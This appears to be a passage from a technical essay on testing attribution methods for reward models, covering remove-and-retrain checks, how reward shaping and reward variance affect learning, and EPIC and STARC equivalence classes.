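*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), which deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new classifier on the altered images and measures the drop in accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy could drop because the pixels mattered or because the altered images differ from those the network was trained on. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) adapts the method to agents that learn from demonstrations. It measures their returns instead of accuracy, and trains several agents for each amount removed.

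One way to check an attribution is to train a new reward model without the feature. This shows whether the data contain the same information elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the original model. Removing the feature can also leak information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how a retrained classifier can learn to infer the label from the shape of the deleted region. Similarly, a grey patch that always covers the ball still shows where the ball is.

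Keeping the reward model fixed and training only a new agent comes closer to testing what an auditor wants to know. Michaud and colleagues did this in their Atari experiments, but hid the score from both the agent and the reward model. A cleaner test would hide the feature only from the reward model. It would also hide a random feature and a low-ranked feature for comparison, and use several seeds for each.

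If the return doesn't fall, the attribution may be wrong, or another feature may carry the same information. Removing related features together helps to tell these apart.

### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

The main objection to this approach is that real agents are not optimal. Shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it changes what an agent experiences while learning, so it may change which policy the agent ends up with.

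For example, suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every action, tries each action at the depot once, and then always takes the one with the higher estimate. After each action, it replaces that action's estimate with the reward plus 0.9 times its best estimate for the next state. Parking earns 6. Setting out earns 2, and the lobby's estimate is still 0, so the estimate for setting out becomes 2. The robot therefore parks from then on and never learns that setting out is worth 11.

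When the reward is shaped with the optimal value function, the robot gets 0 for reaching the lobby, 0 for the delivery and −5 for parking, as calculated earlier. After one try of each action, its estimates are 0 for setting out and −5 for parking, so it sets out every time. An invariant attribution gives the original and shaped rewards identical scores, even though this robot delivers parcels only under the shaped one.

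More exploration would remove the difference here. Jenner and Gleave say that the issue matters most where finding a good policy is hard, and that even then it takes experience to judge how shaping will affect an algorithm. Muslimani and colleagues say that the final policy is not enough to judge a reward in online learning, where performance during training counts. They measured the area under the learning curve as well as the final return.

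### Reward variance in language models

A related problem is that language model training can be slow when the reward variance is low. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* It is how much the scores vary between the responses the language model is likely to write to the same prompt. Low variance makes the training objective nearly flat, which slows progress. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this lower bound.

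This holds however accurate the reward model is. In one experiment, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on several rewards, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. One of the rewards ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar scores, and training on it raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. The table shows how properties of the rewards correlated with progress after one pass through the training prompts.

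| Property | Increase in the reward used for training | Increase in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful. They come from only a few rewards, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. In longer training, less accurate rewards also stopped improving the true reward sooner and sometimes made it worse.

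This result is only a limited objection to invariant attribution. A prompt shift adds the same number to every response's score, so it does not affect the variance. Rescaling by λ multiplies the variance by λ², but Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on the same scale first, and GRPO removes differences in scale anyway. Their low-variance reward instead kept the order of the responses and shrank the gaps between them, which is harmless for best-of-n sampling because only the order matters there. The experiment is therefore evidence against using an attribution designed for best-of-n to explain a reward that will train a model.

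Reward variance also depends on the language model. The same reward can give clearly different scores to one model's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all the language models. An attribution computed from the reward alone cannot show this dependence.

### Reporting the shaping separately

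One reply to the objection is to report the shaping instead of discarding it. With EPIC's canonical form, every reward splits into

R = C(R) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + constant

where Φ(s) is minus the average reward for jumping from s to a random state. Gradients add, so the raw saliency map splits the same way. In the three-feature example, the invariant map shows only x₁ and x₃, and the shaping map shows only x₂. Someone who wants to know what the reward favours can use the first map, while someone planning a training run would look at both.

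For a language-model reward, the report could include an attribution of the score differences between responses, the average score for each prompt, and the standard deviation of the scores under a named starting model. Only the standard deviation would reflect the effect that Razin and colleagues found.

This reply only partly succeeds. The split depends on the choice of canonical form, and a shaping map shows which features could affect learning but not whether they help. In the robot example, the map would show a large potential but not that it helps a robot that explores too little. To test that, we would have to train agents on both R and C(R) and compare their learning curves. Results from one algorithm with one setting could be misleading. When Muslimani and colleagues compared rewards, they averaged over three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten seeds, or 540 training runs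 for each reward. That is feasible in a small gridworld but not for a large language model.

### An equivalence class of the wrong size

An attribution can also pass every test above and still mislead, if it ignores the wrong set of changes.

A class that is too wide hides features that will matter later. In the loading-bay example, an attribution of the advantage is the same for the original and redistributed rewards, although their optimal policies differ once building work changes the robot's route. The symptom is a blank area over the next state, which is easy to miss. Removing features and retraining in the original environment would not expose the problem either, because the difference is harmless there. The remedy is to recompute the attribution and repeat the planted edits with the transition probabilities and discount factors that might apply after deployment.

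A class that is too narrow has the opposite symptom, a map crowded with features that cannot affect the task. The weather, for example, has a high EPIC distance, but removing it from the reward and retraining the agent would not lower the return. A duplicated feature can also score high in a gradient map even though removing one copy does not lower the return. Removing both copies does lower it, which distinguishes duplicates from features like the weather.

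Computing both the EPIC and the STARC distance for each masked feature helps to show where the feature matters. If the STARC distance is above zero, the feature affects how policies rank in the present environment. It can matter only in a different environment if the STARC distance is zero but the EPIC distance is not. Jenner and Gleave suggest that a class between these two might suit people who partly know how the environment could change. But the later work on transition graphs found that knowing which transitions are possible often does not make any more changes safe, so a useful intermediate class would probably need more specific knowledge, such as which probabilities will stay the same.
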